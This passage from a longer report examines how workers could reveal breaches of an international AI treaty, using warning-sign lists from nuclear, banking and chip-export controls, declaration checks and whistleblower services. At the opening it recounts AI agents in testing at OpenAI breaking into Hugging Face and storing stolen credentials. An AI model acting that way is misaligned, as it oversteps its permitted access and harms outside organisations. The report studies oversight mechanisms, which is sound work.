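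The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to examine an outside account where the agents had stored files, and they found Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials there. When they warned Hugging Face on 20 July, it replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

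OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner, and Metz and Stone lead with this in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack of Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) goes further, saying the company missed several of these signs and failed to act. Only a few of OpenAI's staff used the model that did most of the hacking, but the company doesn't blame tenting for the delay, and ordinary divisions between teams may be enough to explain it.

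OpenAI now plans to centralize its incident response. The same people could then see observations like those from May, June and July, and might stop a test before it harms anyone outside the company. But OpenAI's staff confirmed the link to this attack by comparing credentials with Hugging Face, and reorganizing OpenAI would not have given them the victim's records.

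## Lists of warning signs in nuclear inspection, banking and chip exports

OpenAI's staff saw early signs of the attack on Hugging Face without recognizing what they meant. In fields with a longer history of violations, authorities have written lists of warning signs for nuclear inspectors, bank employees and chip exporters. Like AI staff, these people usually see only part of what is going on. But most of them are watching someone else, such as a foreign state or a customer, while an insider at an AI company would be watching her own employer.

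### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't using them to make weapons. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors made twice-yearly visits to the facilities Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research center. Thome (1992), who served on the IAEA team that investigated Iraq after the war, wrote that what was known about the country was limited to what these visits had shown.

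In 1991 the IAEA discovered that Iraq had an advanced nuclear weapons program. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002) notes that the country had outwardly been in full compliance until then. According to one inspector's assessment on exportcontrols.info, Iraq was on course to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, by the mid-1990s. The IAEA could have measured all the uranium at Tuwaitha correctly and still missed the weapons program. To find it, someone would have had to recognize signs at undeclared sites or in what Iraq was buying and building.

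The IAEA responded with the Programme 93+2 reforms, which produced a reference work called the Physical Model. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA Department*, compare it to an encyclopedia. It has a volume for each step in making nuclear fuel or weapons material, with chapters on the different processes for carrying out that step. For each process, it lists the equipment, materials and techniques that would indicate its use. The lists include dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses and which states don't always have to declare.

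IAEA staff and consultants rate each indicator as strong, medium or weak, depending on how specific it is to one process. The reason for such ratings is easiest to see with a little arithmetic:

odds of a breach after seeing a sign = odds before × (how often the sign appears with a breach ÷ how often it appears without one)

Suppose analysts think there is a 1 percent chance that a country has a hidden enrichment plant. One sign appears in 80 percent of countries that have such a plant and in 40 percent of those that don't. Seeing it raises the chance to only about 2 percent. Another sign appears in just 20 percent of countries with a hidden plant, but in only 0.1 percent of the others. Seeing that one raises the chance to about 67 percent, although most cheats would never show it. (These percentages are invented.)

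Reed and Feldman think a warning sign shouldn't be judged only by how specific it is to one process. Plants use uranium hexafluoride, for example, in several enrichment methods and in other steps too. An inspector who found some couldn't tell from it which process a state was running, but would always want to know why it was there. Under an AI treaty, a verifier would also want to know why any large cluster was there.

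They would also like the IAEA to rate how necessary each item is. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it fast, can have rotors made of carbon fiber or of maraging steel, a strong alloy. A state that knows inspectors are watching for one material could buy the other. Signs that a cheat can't avoid producing are more useful. For a large training run, these would include its chips and electricity use.

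The meaning of a sign also depends on when and where it appears. A machine that winds carbon fiber into rotors is used in a centrifuge workshop, not in a working enrichment plant. Similarly, a contractor who lays cable between two data centers might see preparations for a joint training run months before any engineer sees the run.

The main users of the Physical Model are State Evaluation Groups, the IAEA teams that assess what each country is doing. They compare a state's declarations with inspectors' findings, trade data and published information. These analysts recognize the breach, often from scattered and incomplete evidence, so nobody at a secret plant has to. Reed and Feldman explain how the model helps with this work, but they don't say how many hidden activities it has helped find or how many false leads it has produced.

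### What exporters and customs officers can read

Some of the Physical Model's indicators also appear on the public lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. One list covers goods designed specially for nuclear use, and another covers dual-use goods. The Physical Model itself seems to be mainly for internal use. The IAEA wrote it for its own inspection and analysis work, and Reed and Feldman mention that it contains images and technical data that are hard to find in open sources.

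This division is sensible because an exporter needs to know which goods require a license, but doesn't need a detailed account of how to make centrifuge parts, which would also help someone who wanted to build a centrifuge. The strength ratings are sensitive because they would show a cheat which purchases attract the least attention.

Customs officers need the same information in another form. A control list might define a steel tube by its strength and diameter, but an officer can't judge a tube's strength by looking at a crate. Courses such as the US government's Commodity Identification Training teach officers what controlled goods look like, so they can stop a suspicious shipment and ask a specialist. Reed and Feldman suggest something similar for the IAEA's trade analysts. They would add typical suppliers, brands and pictures of equipment packed for shipping to the Physical Model, and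 have generalists use the model as a first filter before consulting an expert.

This division of labor would suit AI staff too. A data center technician who learned what to pass on wouldn't have to decide whether it was a breach. A course for customs officers should be judged by how many controlled shipments they still miss and how many ordinary pumps and tubes they hold up, because the number of people who have taken it isn't evidence that it works.

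### Thirteen thousand bank reports a day

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when a transaction looks like money laundering. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million reports for the year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day. The total three years earlier was 4.3 million. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, also cites FinCEN but gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, so the two figures evidently rest on different counts.

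FinCEN publishes red flags, its term for warning signs, in alerts and advisories to financial institutions. Its topics in fiscal year 2025 included Iranian oil smuggling, Mexican cartels and deepfake fraud. Filers use signs like these. Orrick (2026), a law firm, summarized an analysis of reports about suspected human smuggling, nearly all of them from money transfer companies and similar businesses. In 59 percent of the reports from those businesses, the filer cited a relationship between sender and recipient that it couldn't verify. But this sign would also fit many people who send money to a friend.

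A report usually starts when a cashier notices something odd or a monitoring program flags it. The bank's compliance staff look into it and decide whether to file, and they are not allowed to tell the customer. The cashier doesn't have to show that anyone committed a crime. Once the report is filed, investigators from hundreds of agencies can find it in FinCEN's database, which they searched more than 63 million times in the 2025 fiscal year.

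Investigators can also question the banks. That year they sent 1,065 requests through FinCEN, asking nearly 14,000 institutions whether they had accounts or transactions matching any of 6,883 suspects. They received more than 64,000 positive responses. A cashier could not have known that a customer was under investigation or held accounts at other banks. The verifier of an AI treaty could ask every large data center whether it had trained a particular model, and would get answers even from staff who had not suspected a breach.

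It is harder to tell how well bank staff recognize laundering. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, opened 11.7 percent of their cases in the 2025 fiscal year because of a bank filing, usually a suspicious activity report. In 88.6 percent of the new cases, the main suspect had at least one filing on record. Reports therefore seem to add to existing cases more often than they start new ones. FinCEN doesn't say how many of the 4.8 million reports concerned an actual crime, so its figures don't show the rate of false alarms.

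The total may also reflect the policies of a few large companies more than how alert cashiers are. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), ten institutions filed about 45 percent of that year's reports.

FinCEN's whistleblower program is a closer comparison for AI staff, because it takes reports about violations of the banking rules themselves, which a bank's own employees may witness. FinCEN evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals in the 2025 fiscal year. The small number doesn't prove that bank employees are reluctant to report their employers, since the law requires banks to report customers and FinCEN hasn't begun taking applications for whistleblower awards. But the number of reports banks file about customers is the wrong basis for estimating how many reports a verifier would receive from AI insiders.

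### Deposits just under $10,000

Banks also have to report any cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. They filed 21.5 million of these currency transaction reports in the 2025 fiscal year. This rule is easy for staff to apply, but launderers know it too. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), a study of how the US enforces its money laundering laws, describes how launderers "smurf", or break a large sum into deposits below the threshold.

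Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* explains that a bank must now add up a customer's cash transactions over a business day, even if they happen at different branches or in different accounts. If a customer deposits $4,000 at each of three branches on a Tuesday, the bank has to report the total of $12,000, although none of the three cashiers has seen anything unusual. If the customer makes the same deposits on three different days, the daily totals stay below the reporting threshold.

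In 1986, Congress also made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even when the money is legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant was trying to avoid the report.

Suspicious activity reports, which began in 1996, can catch the customer who spreads deposits over three days. A bank that notices repeated deposits just below $10,000 can report the pattern regardless of the daily totals. Takáts says regulators deliberately left the word "suspicious" vague so that launderers couldn't learn exactly how to avoid a report and banks would have to keep studying how laundering works.

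All of these rules could be adapted for a compute threshold, which developers could evade by splitting training jobs. Daily totals are the most helpful model for an employee who sees only one job, because software can add up the compute used by all of them. Whether a job broke a ban on deliberate splitting would again depend on her managers' intentions. A vague duty to report suspicious jobs would let her act on a hunch.

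### When silence costs more than a false alarm

A vague duty to report causes problems when the penalty for not reporting is high. Takáts notes that the government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. One false report concerned Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. In Takáts's model, checking a transaction gives a bank a rough signal of whether it is laundering. The bank can't pass on everything it knows, so the government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and then decides how hard to investigate.

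After a reassuring signal, the bank will still file a report if

chance that it is laundering anyway × chance that the government finds out × fine > cost of filing

This example follows the model's method but uses invented numbers. A bank checks 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and its checks are right 90 percent of the time. They flag 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and 990 innocent ones. If the bank reports only the flagged transactions, it files 1,080 reports, and one in 12 is correct. The other 8,920 transactions include 10 cases of laundering, or about 0.11 percent.

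Suppose that filing a report costs $50 and that the government has a 5 percent chance of uncovering laundering in a transaction the bank didn't report. The bank's expected loss from not reporting an unflagged transaction is 0.0011 × 0.05 × the fine, which reaches $50 when the fine is about $892,000. Above that, the bank saves money by reporting all 10,000 transactions. Only one report in 100 is then correct, which is no better than picking customers at random.

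Takáts calls this "crying wolf". In the extreme case where the bank reports everything, the government convicts no more launderers than it would with no reports, and society also pays for the checks and paperwork. He recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of needless reports. He also finds that the best fine falls as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more, which already makes it riskier for the bank not to report.

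American data from the time fit the model, but don't prove it. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual increase in reports by banks more than doubled after 2001. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, though prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. But FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks seemed to be filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

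Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they didn't inspect. The inspected banks filed more suspicious transaction reports afterwards, mainly where the inspection led to action against the bank, even if only a letter of reprimand. High-quality reports increased as well as poor ones.

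Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that reporting rose and the quality of information fell in most countries they studied, but the Netherlands avoided this problem. Gara and colleagues attribute the Dutch result to supervisors who relied on education, whereas American authorities preferred harsh sanctions.

Pressure to report doesn't always make the reports useless. When Italian inspectors ask a bank why it didn't report a particular transaction, a good explanation can save it from a penalty. A treaty that punished AI engineers for failing to report a breach would need to allow a similar defense. Otherwise each engineer would be safest reporting every large job, and the verifier would have to find the unlawful ones among them.

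### Red flags for buyers of AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have tried to get around the restrictions. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists 11 red flags for companies that sell or ship these chips. One is that the buyer "has little to no presence online", and another is that "the ultimate delivery or installation address is unknown".

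Different people would notice different signs, and each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Red flag | Who might notice it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Sales staff | The company is new |
| The customer has little or no presence online | Sales or compliance staff | The company is small or private |
| Nobody knows where the chips will be installed | Shipping staff | The buyer is still choosing a site |
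| The data center can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Engineers, electricians or site visitors | The building is unfinished |
| A cloud company can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China | The cloud company's account managers | The users have complicated owners |

Some of these signs will produce many false alarms. The first two red flags on BIS's list are a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022 and one that received some but has had a significant increase since. Together they cover almost every company that has joined or expanded in the AI boom. xAI, for example, started in 2023, so it would have matched the first. BIS is more careful about residential addresses, which count only if the buyer orders more chips than one person could plausibly use.

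BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can run about 7,000 of them. Those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks at 40 percent of their top speed. An electrician at the site could know how much power it has without seeing a training log.

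A smuggler who reads the guidance can easily avoid some of the red flags, for instance by putting up a website, renting an office and signing whatever statement the seller asks for. Power and cooling are much harder to fake, especially if the seller follows BIS's advice to visit the site or send an independent auditor. Buyers have already adapted to the export rules. BIS says it extended the controls to more countries because Chinese organizations were obtaining chips through third countries and using data centers abroad.

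Chip sellers face legal pressure similar to that on banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the red flags help companies adapt to a new requirement, which bars exporters from going ahead with a sale if they know it will lead to a violation. But a false alarm costs a chip seller more than it costs a bank, because a bank can report a transaction and still process it, while a seller who turns away an honest buyer loses the order. Sellers may therefore be more tempted to explain away a red flag than to raise a false alarm.

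BIS also forbids companies to "self-blind", or keep themselves ignorant to avoid needing a license. An AI treaty could use the same rule against compartmentalization. A company that hid its training logs from its own compliance officer couldn't defend a false declaration by saying the officer hadn't known.

Individual employees may have duties too. An American who helps train an AI model for a company headquartered in China may need a license if she knows the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. As with Maven, though, she might not know who the final user is.

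In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion* (2025) still listed only the guidance's original adoption, though a tracker can miss later changes. BIS drew the 11 red flags from smuggling schemes it had identified. The guidance doesn't give figures on how often each one appeared in those schemes or among honest buyers, and a seller needs both to tell which flags deserve the most weight.

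### Does training produce more tips?

Lists are useful only if people learn them, and the best-known figures on training come from workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organization they worked for. Tips led to the discovery of 43 percent of these frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees sent 55 percent of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds.

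The report also claims that employees whose organizations provided fraud training were more than twice as likely to send a tip that exposed a fraud. This seems to rest on the finding that 71 percent of the employees who sent such tips had received training and 29 percent had not. But training is common, and 67 percent of the organizations in the study provided it to their employees. If training made no difference, about 67 percent of the tips would come from trained employees anyway. The fair comparison is

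(71 ÷ 29) ÷ (67 ÷ 33) ≈ 1.2

so trained workplaces produced about 1.2 times as many of these tips as untrained ones, relative to their numbers. Even this is only approximate, because the two percentages come from different sets of answers.

The remaining difference may also have causes other than training. Among organizations with at least 100 employees, 77 percent train their staff and 85 percent have a hotline for reporting fraud, compared with 25 and 24 percent of smaller ones. Trained employees are therefore more likely to have a hotline, which could explain why they send more tips. Managers who pay for training may also be more willing to listen, which would encourage people to speak up.

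The study includes only frauds that someone discovered and a certified examiner investigated. Unnoticed frauds are missing for organizations both with and without training, and nobody knows which group has more of them. If untrained staff miss more frauds, the study understates the benefit of training. Median losses were $85,000 at organizations with employee training and $141,000 at those without, but this comparison has the same problems. ACFE words this finding more carefully, saying that controls such as training are "associated with" lower losses.

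The evidence on warning signs has a similar gap. ACFE reports that 84 percent of fraudsters showed at least one behavioral red flag, such as refusing to take vacations or being unusually close to a supplier. It doesn't report how many honest employees do the same, so a manager can't tell how much suspicion the behavior deserves.

An employer that loses money to fraud usually wants to hear about it, but a company that is breaking an AI treaty may not want its staff to report the breach. The closest cases to this in the study are frauds by owners and executives. In these cases too, median losses were less than half as large at organizations that trained their staff, which suggests that staff training might help even when the culprits are in charge. But employees who reported a fraud without using a hotline or another formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, who in a treaty breach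 might be the person who ordered the training run.

A better test of training would assign it at random. An AI company could give half of its data center teams a short course on the treaty, then plant harmless signs of a breach, such as a job missing from the logs. It would have to count each group's false alarms as well as the signs it caught, because otherwise a course that taught people to report everything would look like a success.

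## Letting staff check what their employer declared

Training courses and lists of warning signs help staff who notice something odd, but nothing looked odd to the cluster operator in the example of the six training jobs. The operator could have recognized the breach only by seeing the company's report.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes letting staff see the part of their employer's declaration that concerns their own work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that an employee who isn't aware of any violation may still know something that contradicts the declaration. For example, an operator who reads that the cluster ran one training job in March, but remembers six, can spot the discrepancy without knowing what the treaty allows.

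Baker and colleagues' working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, describes six ways to verify an agreement. Three use hardware in or around AI chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Declaration checks are part of the whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues have in mind projects that use thousands of chips for months, which are larger than six jobs on 512 chips, but the procedure would work the same way for smaller projects.

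### One computer and two supervisors

The simplest version needs only a personal computer and a room:

1. The company loads part of its declaration onto the computer, such as training code and a breakdown of how much computation each project received.
2. The verifier takes a cryptographic hash of what the company has loaded.
3. An employee reads the entries that relate to her work. One representative of the company and one of the verifier stay in the room, but neither can see her screen or keyboard.
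4. She tells the verifier in private if an entry is wrong.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one word of the file gives a different hash, and in practice nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. The hash stops the company from using two versions of its declaration. If the company showed staff an honest list of six jobs but gave the verifier's software a list of one, the hashes wouldn't match.

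The company's representative makes sure nobody copies the files, and the verifier's representative makes sure the employee gets to read them. The company can't see her screen, which makes it harder to intimidate her. The verifier never reads the declaration in this room and learns only the hash and what she chooses to report.

Both sides would agree in advance on what an employee may report. Baker and colleagues suggest letting her describe the suspected violation in general terms, with enough detail to investigate it, but not hand over models, data or code. The two sides would also agree on the verifier's questions, so that the company could later ask its staff whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets. This is a sensible protection, but a dishonest company could use the same conversation to find out what an employee had reported.

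If the company also chose which entries she reads, it could leave out the false ones. It would be safer to show each person every entry for the clusters, models and dates they worked on. The engineer on job three could then notice that her own job was missing.

Baker and colleagues mention that the employee can instead give the verifier facts that should match the declaration, such as how many chips her job used, and a secure computer compares the two. This is easier for her, since she doesn't have to decide whether a difference matters or whether to accuse her employer, and she may never learn that the two differed.

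### Visits that everyone makes

An employee who finds a mismatch still has to report it safely. A state that is cheating might film her or tamper with her computer. Encrypted connections and Tor, a network that hides who contacts whom online, don't protect her from a camera behind her desk.

Baker and colleagues therefore prefer visits to a building that the verifier has secured, perhaps an office near the company's own. The company would have to send relevant staff there regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that its length wouldn't reveal who had reported something.

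They doubt that the largest firms could send every employee. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so visits might be limited to the most relevant staff, though this would miss some witnesses. But the burden of sending everyone may be manageable, since one hour a year for each of 100,000 people would fill about 50 rooms during working hours. Two great powers could provide those rooms if they cared enough about the treaty. More frequent visits would be harder to arrange.

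A company could also send the wrong people. The verifier could compare the attendee list with publications and social media, test whether each person knows what someone in that job should know, and check that the number of staff is normal for the work. Anyone the company sent under a false identity could expose the deception too.

### Who would know about which breach

Baker and colleagues list the staff who would have information about three kinds of violation. The table summarizes their list.

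| Violation | Staff who would know something |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about a known AI project | Researchers and engineers on the project; officials and managers who ordered the violation; specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment |
| An undeclared project on a known cluster | All of these kinds of staff, plus people who manage or oversee the cluster and engineers whose lawful project the company altered as cover |
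| An undeclared cluster | Most of these kinds of staff, plus builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers of chips and power, and finance, procurement and legal staff |

More physical breaches involve more people. A false statement about how a company tested a model may involve only a few researchers, while a secret data center needs electricians. Some of the people involved are accomplices, and others have no idea that anything is wrong. An official who ordered the violation already knows about it, so they learn nothing from reading the declaration. Checking the declaration is most useful for the cluster staff, the suppliers and the engineers on the lawful project.

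Baker and colleagues counted the names in the published credits of three model families from 2023 and 2024 to show how many people a large AI project involves. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors. Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, 222 of them core, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini, 712 of them core. The companies didn't define these terms consistently. The GPT-4 figures leave out Microsoft, which provided the infrastructure, and all three lists probably leave out people who built or maintained the data centers.

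These counts are now mainly of historical interest. They also come from projects the companies wanted to publicize. A company breaking a treaty would try to use fewer people, and it wouldn't publish their names.

### The arithmetic of many witnesses

With invented rates, a short formula shows why the number of people matters:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance that one person reports)^(number of people)

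Suppose each person who checks the declaration has a 3 percent chance of noticing and reporting a real mismatch. With 100 people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. With 8 people, it is about 22 percent.

The formula assumes that everyone has the same 3 percent chance of reporting, and that one person's silence doesn't change the odds for the next. Compartmentalization undermines both assumptions. If only 8 of the 100 people ever handled the undeclared jobs, the other 92 read accurate entries about their own work and confirm them. The verifier has carried out 100 checks, but the chance of a report is only 22 percent.

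The verifier usually won't know how well the company has divided the work. Suppose the secrecy is equally likely to be perfect, so that nobody notices anything, or to fail, so that each person has a 6 percent chance of reporting. Each person's chance is still 3 percent on average, but the chance of at least one report from 100 people falls from 95 percent to about 50. Adding another thousand people wouldn't raise it above 50 percent, because they wouldn't notice anything either if the secrecy were perfect.

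Repeated visits have a similar problem. If eight people each visit four times a year, the formula gives 62 percent. But someone who stayed silent out of loyalty in March will probably stay silent in June too, so the true figure would be lower.

The chance of getting at least one mistaken report grows with the number of checks, just as the chance of getting a real one does. If 1 percent of checks produce a false report, perhaps because an employee misremembers a date, then 100 checks give a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A verifier that ran this many checks on each company and treated every report as proof would accuse most of the honest ones.

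The verifier could reduce false alarms by waiting until two people dispute the same entry. If honest errors fall at random on 20 entries, the chance that two of them land on the same entry is between 2 and 3 percent. If all 100 people can see a real mismatch, the chance that at least two report it is still about 80 percent. If only 8 can see it, the chance falls to about 2 percent, so the verifier would need to follow up on the first report about a small, secretive project. The rule would also fail if many employees misunderstood the same definition, because they would all wrongly dispute the same entry.

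Baker and colleagues expect some evidence to be ambiguous and suggest that the verifier respond in stages. It could start by asking for clarification, which might be enough if the company had recorded a job under another name. If doubts remained, it could interview more people and inspect more of the suspicious cluster's work, then ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that the company switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Employees' reports would be much less risky to honest companies if most reports led only to a request for clarification.

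### Loyal staff and small circles

Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear how well whistleblower programs work, because that depends on how many accomplices a breach needs and how loyal they are. A state might use a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. It might also compartmentalize the work so well that the only people with relevant knowledge are willing to lie.

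They suggest encouraging staff to report through training, financial rewards, asylum and public statements that whistleblowing is legitimate. To discourage invented accusations, the verifier could pay rewards only for reports it confirms independently. But they admit that these incentives might not overcome a determined effort to keep staff divided and loyal.

A better reply is that other kinds of verification would force a cheat to involve more people. A state trying to fool monitors on its AI chips might need hardware specialists, someone to tamper with equipment, or an accomplice at the manufacturer. An interviewee with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires approvals and testing. If defeating the monitors raised the number of people involved from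 8 to 40, the invented 3 percent rate would give a 70 percent chance of a report.

This still depends on each new accomplice having some chance of talking. Biopreparat's long record without a defection casts doubt on that, and a state that needs 32 more people will look for the ones it trusts most.

### Ordinary interviews

A verifier could also interview staff without showing them the declaration. Scher and Thiergart rate both interviews and whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year, and would hold the interviews on neutral ground. They are estimating how quickly states could set up the interviews, which might still fail to catch a cheat.

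Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about interviews, which help only if the person knows something relevant and is willing to reveal it. A legal duty to tell the truth doesn't ensure either. A state could keep the people who know about a breach away from the interviewers, or give the secret work only to people it trusts. Interviews are also a security risk, because a stray remark could reveal something unrelated to the treaty. Harack and colleagues therefore expect states to refuse any thorough interview scheme when the stakes are high. Interviews across an organization could still be enough to establish that it is complying in low-stakes cases.

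They also consider a whistleblower scheme that resembles the declaration check. A state would make sure a designated group knew the relevant facts, and each member would travel separately to a neutral site. Ideally, each person would answer only yes or no, and both the state and the verifier would see only the combined result. This would protect individuals and reveal very few secrets, but the verifier couldn't learn from a "yes" which entry was false. Two people couldn't confirm each other's reports without giving up some of that secrecy.

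Even this scheme wouldn't stop the state from threatening people's families in private or announcing that it would punish the whole group if anyone reported a breach. A state would find it very hard to prove that it had made no such threats. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower systems can help verify fairly open work, such as academic research in open societies, but not military or secret government projects.

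Baker and colleagues recognize most of the same weaknesses but still count whistleblowing as one of their six layers. This seems reasonable if nobody relies on that layer alone. Harack and colleagues show that if a cheat has a 20 percent chance of evading one method and a 5 percent chance of evading another, the chance of evading both is 1 percent if the methods are independent. On the same assumption, a declaration check that fails half the time would still halve the remaining chance of evasion. But threats that silence employees in a declaration check would probably silence them in interviews too, so a verifier shouldn't treat those two methods as independent.

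Unlike declaration checks, interviews may expose a breach that the witness wants to hide, because two people lying about the same project may contradict each other. A company can prepare for this by rehearsing its staff, as Biopreparat did. Baker and colleagues note that much better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

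For an employee who is willing to speak but hasn't noticed anything, a declaration check seems more useful than a question about violations. The engineer on job three would honestly tell an interviewer that she hadn't seen a violation, but if she looked for her job on her employer's declared list, she would find it missing.

### Fewer people, or people who see more

All these methods need human witnesses, and AI systems are taking over more of the work of building AI. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this could make personnel-based verification less effective. If a project with 100 potential witnesses shrank to 20, the chance of at least one report at the invented 3 percent rate would drop from 95 percent to about 46 percent. To bring it back to 95 percent, each remaining person would have to be nearly five times as likely to report.

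Automating AI engineering would remove many of the people best placed to notice a false entry about a training run. One counterargument is that people would still lead the organization, build and maintain the data centers, and oversee how the company used its AI systems. But the leaders are the most likely accomplices, and maintenance workers rarely know what a cluster is computing.

Using AI agents might also weaken compartmentalization in some companies. If agents ran all six training jobs and one engineer supervised them, she would see the total that six engineers had missed. This would help only if she were willing to report it. A company could also keep any one engineer from seeing the total by dividing the supervision or giving it to another AI system.

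Baker and colleagues speculate that developers could train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could remove this behavior, but the people who removed it could become witnesses. Scher and Thiergart are cautious about a similar idea, an agreement that AI systems will not help anyone break international treaties. They think it might take anywhere from one year to possibly a hundred. Users can still trick current models into ignoring their rules, and it may be much harder to give a more advanced system reliable values, so a verifier would be unwise to replace human witnesses with AI ones.

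### A second opinion without the secret

An employee with a vague worry may want advice before deciding whether to report anything. In December 2024, OAISIS (2024), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, launched Third Opinion, a free service that offers such advice. The organization has since become the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains the process. An employee sends a question through Tor without naming herself or her employer or sharing confidential information. She gets a code for logging back in and has to check for replies herself, because AIWI doesn't store an email address. AIWI's staff help her improve the question, sometimes in an anonymous call, and look for experts who have no significant connection to her employer. The experts must agree to keep the question confidential before they see it. AIWI then passes their answers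 and any follow-up questions back to her, and deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

The main skill is turning a secret into a general question. In AIWI's invented example, Tom works at a company that doesn't publish its model tests, and he isn't sure whether this matters. He first asks whether his company should publish them. AIWI helps him ask instead when AI companies should publish such tests and what leading ones have done. AIWI advises people to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could identify the source.

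Under an AI treaty, the engineer on job three could ask an expert through Third Opinion when successive training jobs on an older model count as one run. Her question would disclose nothing about her company, which is useful because laws more clearly protect people who report breaches than people who only ask about them. The expert could tell her the rule, but not whether the other five jobs exist or whether the company reported them. She would still need a declaration check or a colleague to learn that.

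The service may also be too slow for some breaches. Tom's experts take three weeks to answer, but the six jobs finish in about 17 days. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. *Launching Third Opinion*, a post announcing the service, also warns that a court could force AIWI to hand over conversations it hasn't yet deleted.

It is hard to judge how much Third Opinion has helped, because neither the launch post nor AIWI's homepage, which still offered the service in July 2026, gives the number of users or questions. Its founders spoke with more than 50 people in the field over about a year before the launch, which suggests a need for advice but doesn't show how many people use the service. AIWI could count the questions, and how many of them the experts found worrying, without keeping the conversations. Those figures would also help a verifier decide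 whether to offer something similar.

### Evaluators inside the company

Staff at some AI companies may soon be able to talk to an outside evaluator in their own building. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to host embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

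An evaluator who worked beside the staff could hear about an unusual computing job before anyone thought of it as a possible breach. If she could also read the cluster logs and the company's declarations, she could compare them herself, and nobody in the company would have to risk reporting. An engineer might also find it easier to ask a small question of an evaluator they saw every week than to make a formal visit to a verifier.

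Both commitments are voluntary, and neither depends on a treaty. A company hiding a training run from its own staff could try to hide it from the evaluator too. The evaluator would therefore need to be free to choose which logs to examine and which employees to speak to, and to tell a verifier what she found. OpenAI has reportedly limited employees to the projects they have clearance for. An evaluator under the same restriction could work there for a year and see only one of the six jobs.

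## Should verifiers publish a guide to the signs of a breach?

A published guide could reach everyone who works on AI or runs its machines, including contractors and former employees, whereas an evaluator inside one company can talk only to that company's staff. The guide would explain the agreement's terms and list signs that someone was breaking them. The idea goes back to the early nuclear age, when several researchers wanted ordinary citizens to watch for breaches of disarmament treaties. One of them also wanted the inspectors to tell citizens what to look for.

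### Inspection by the people

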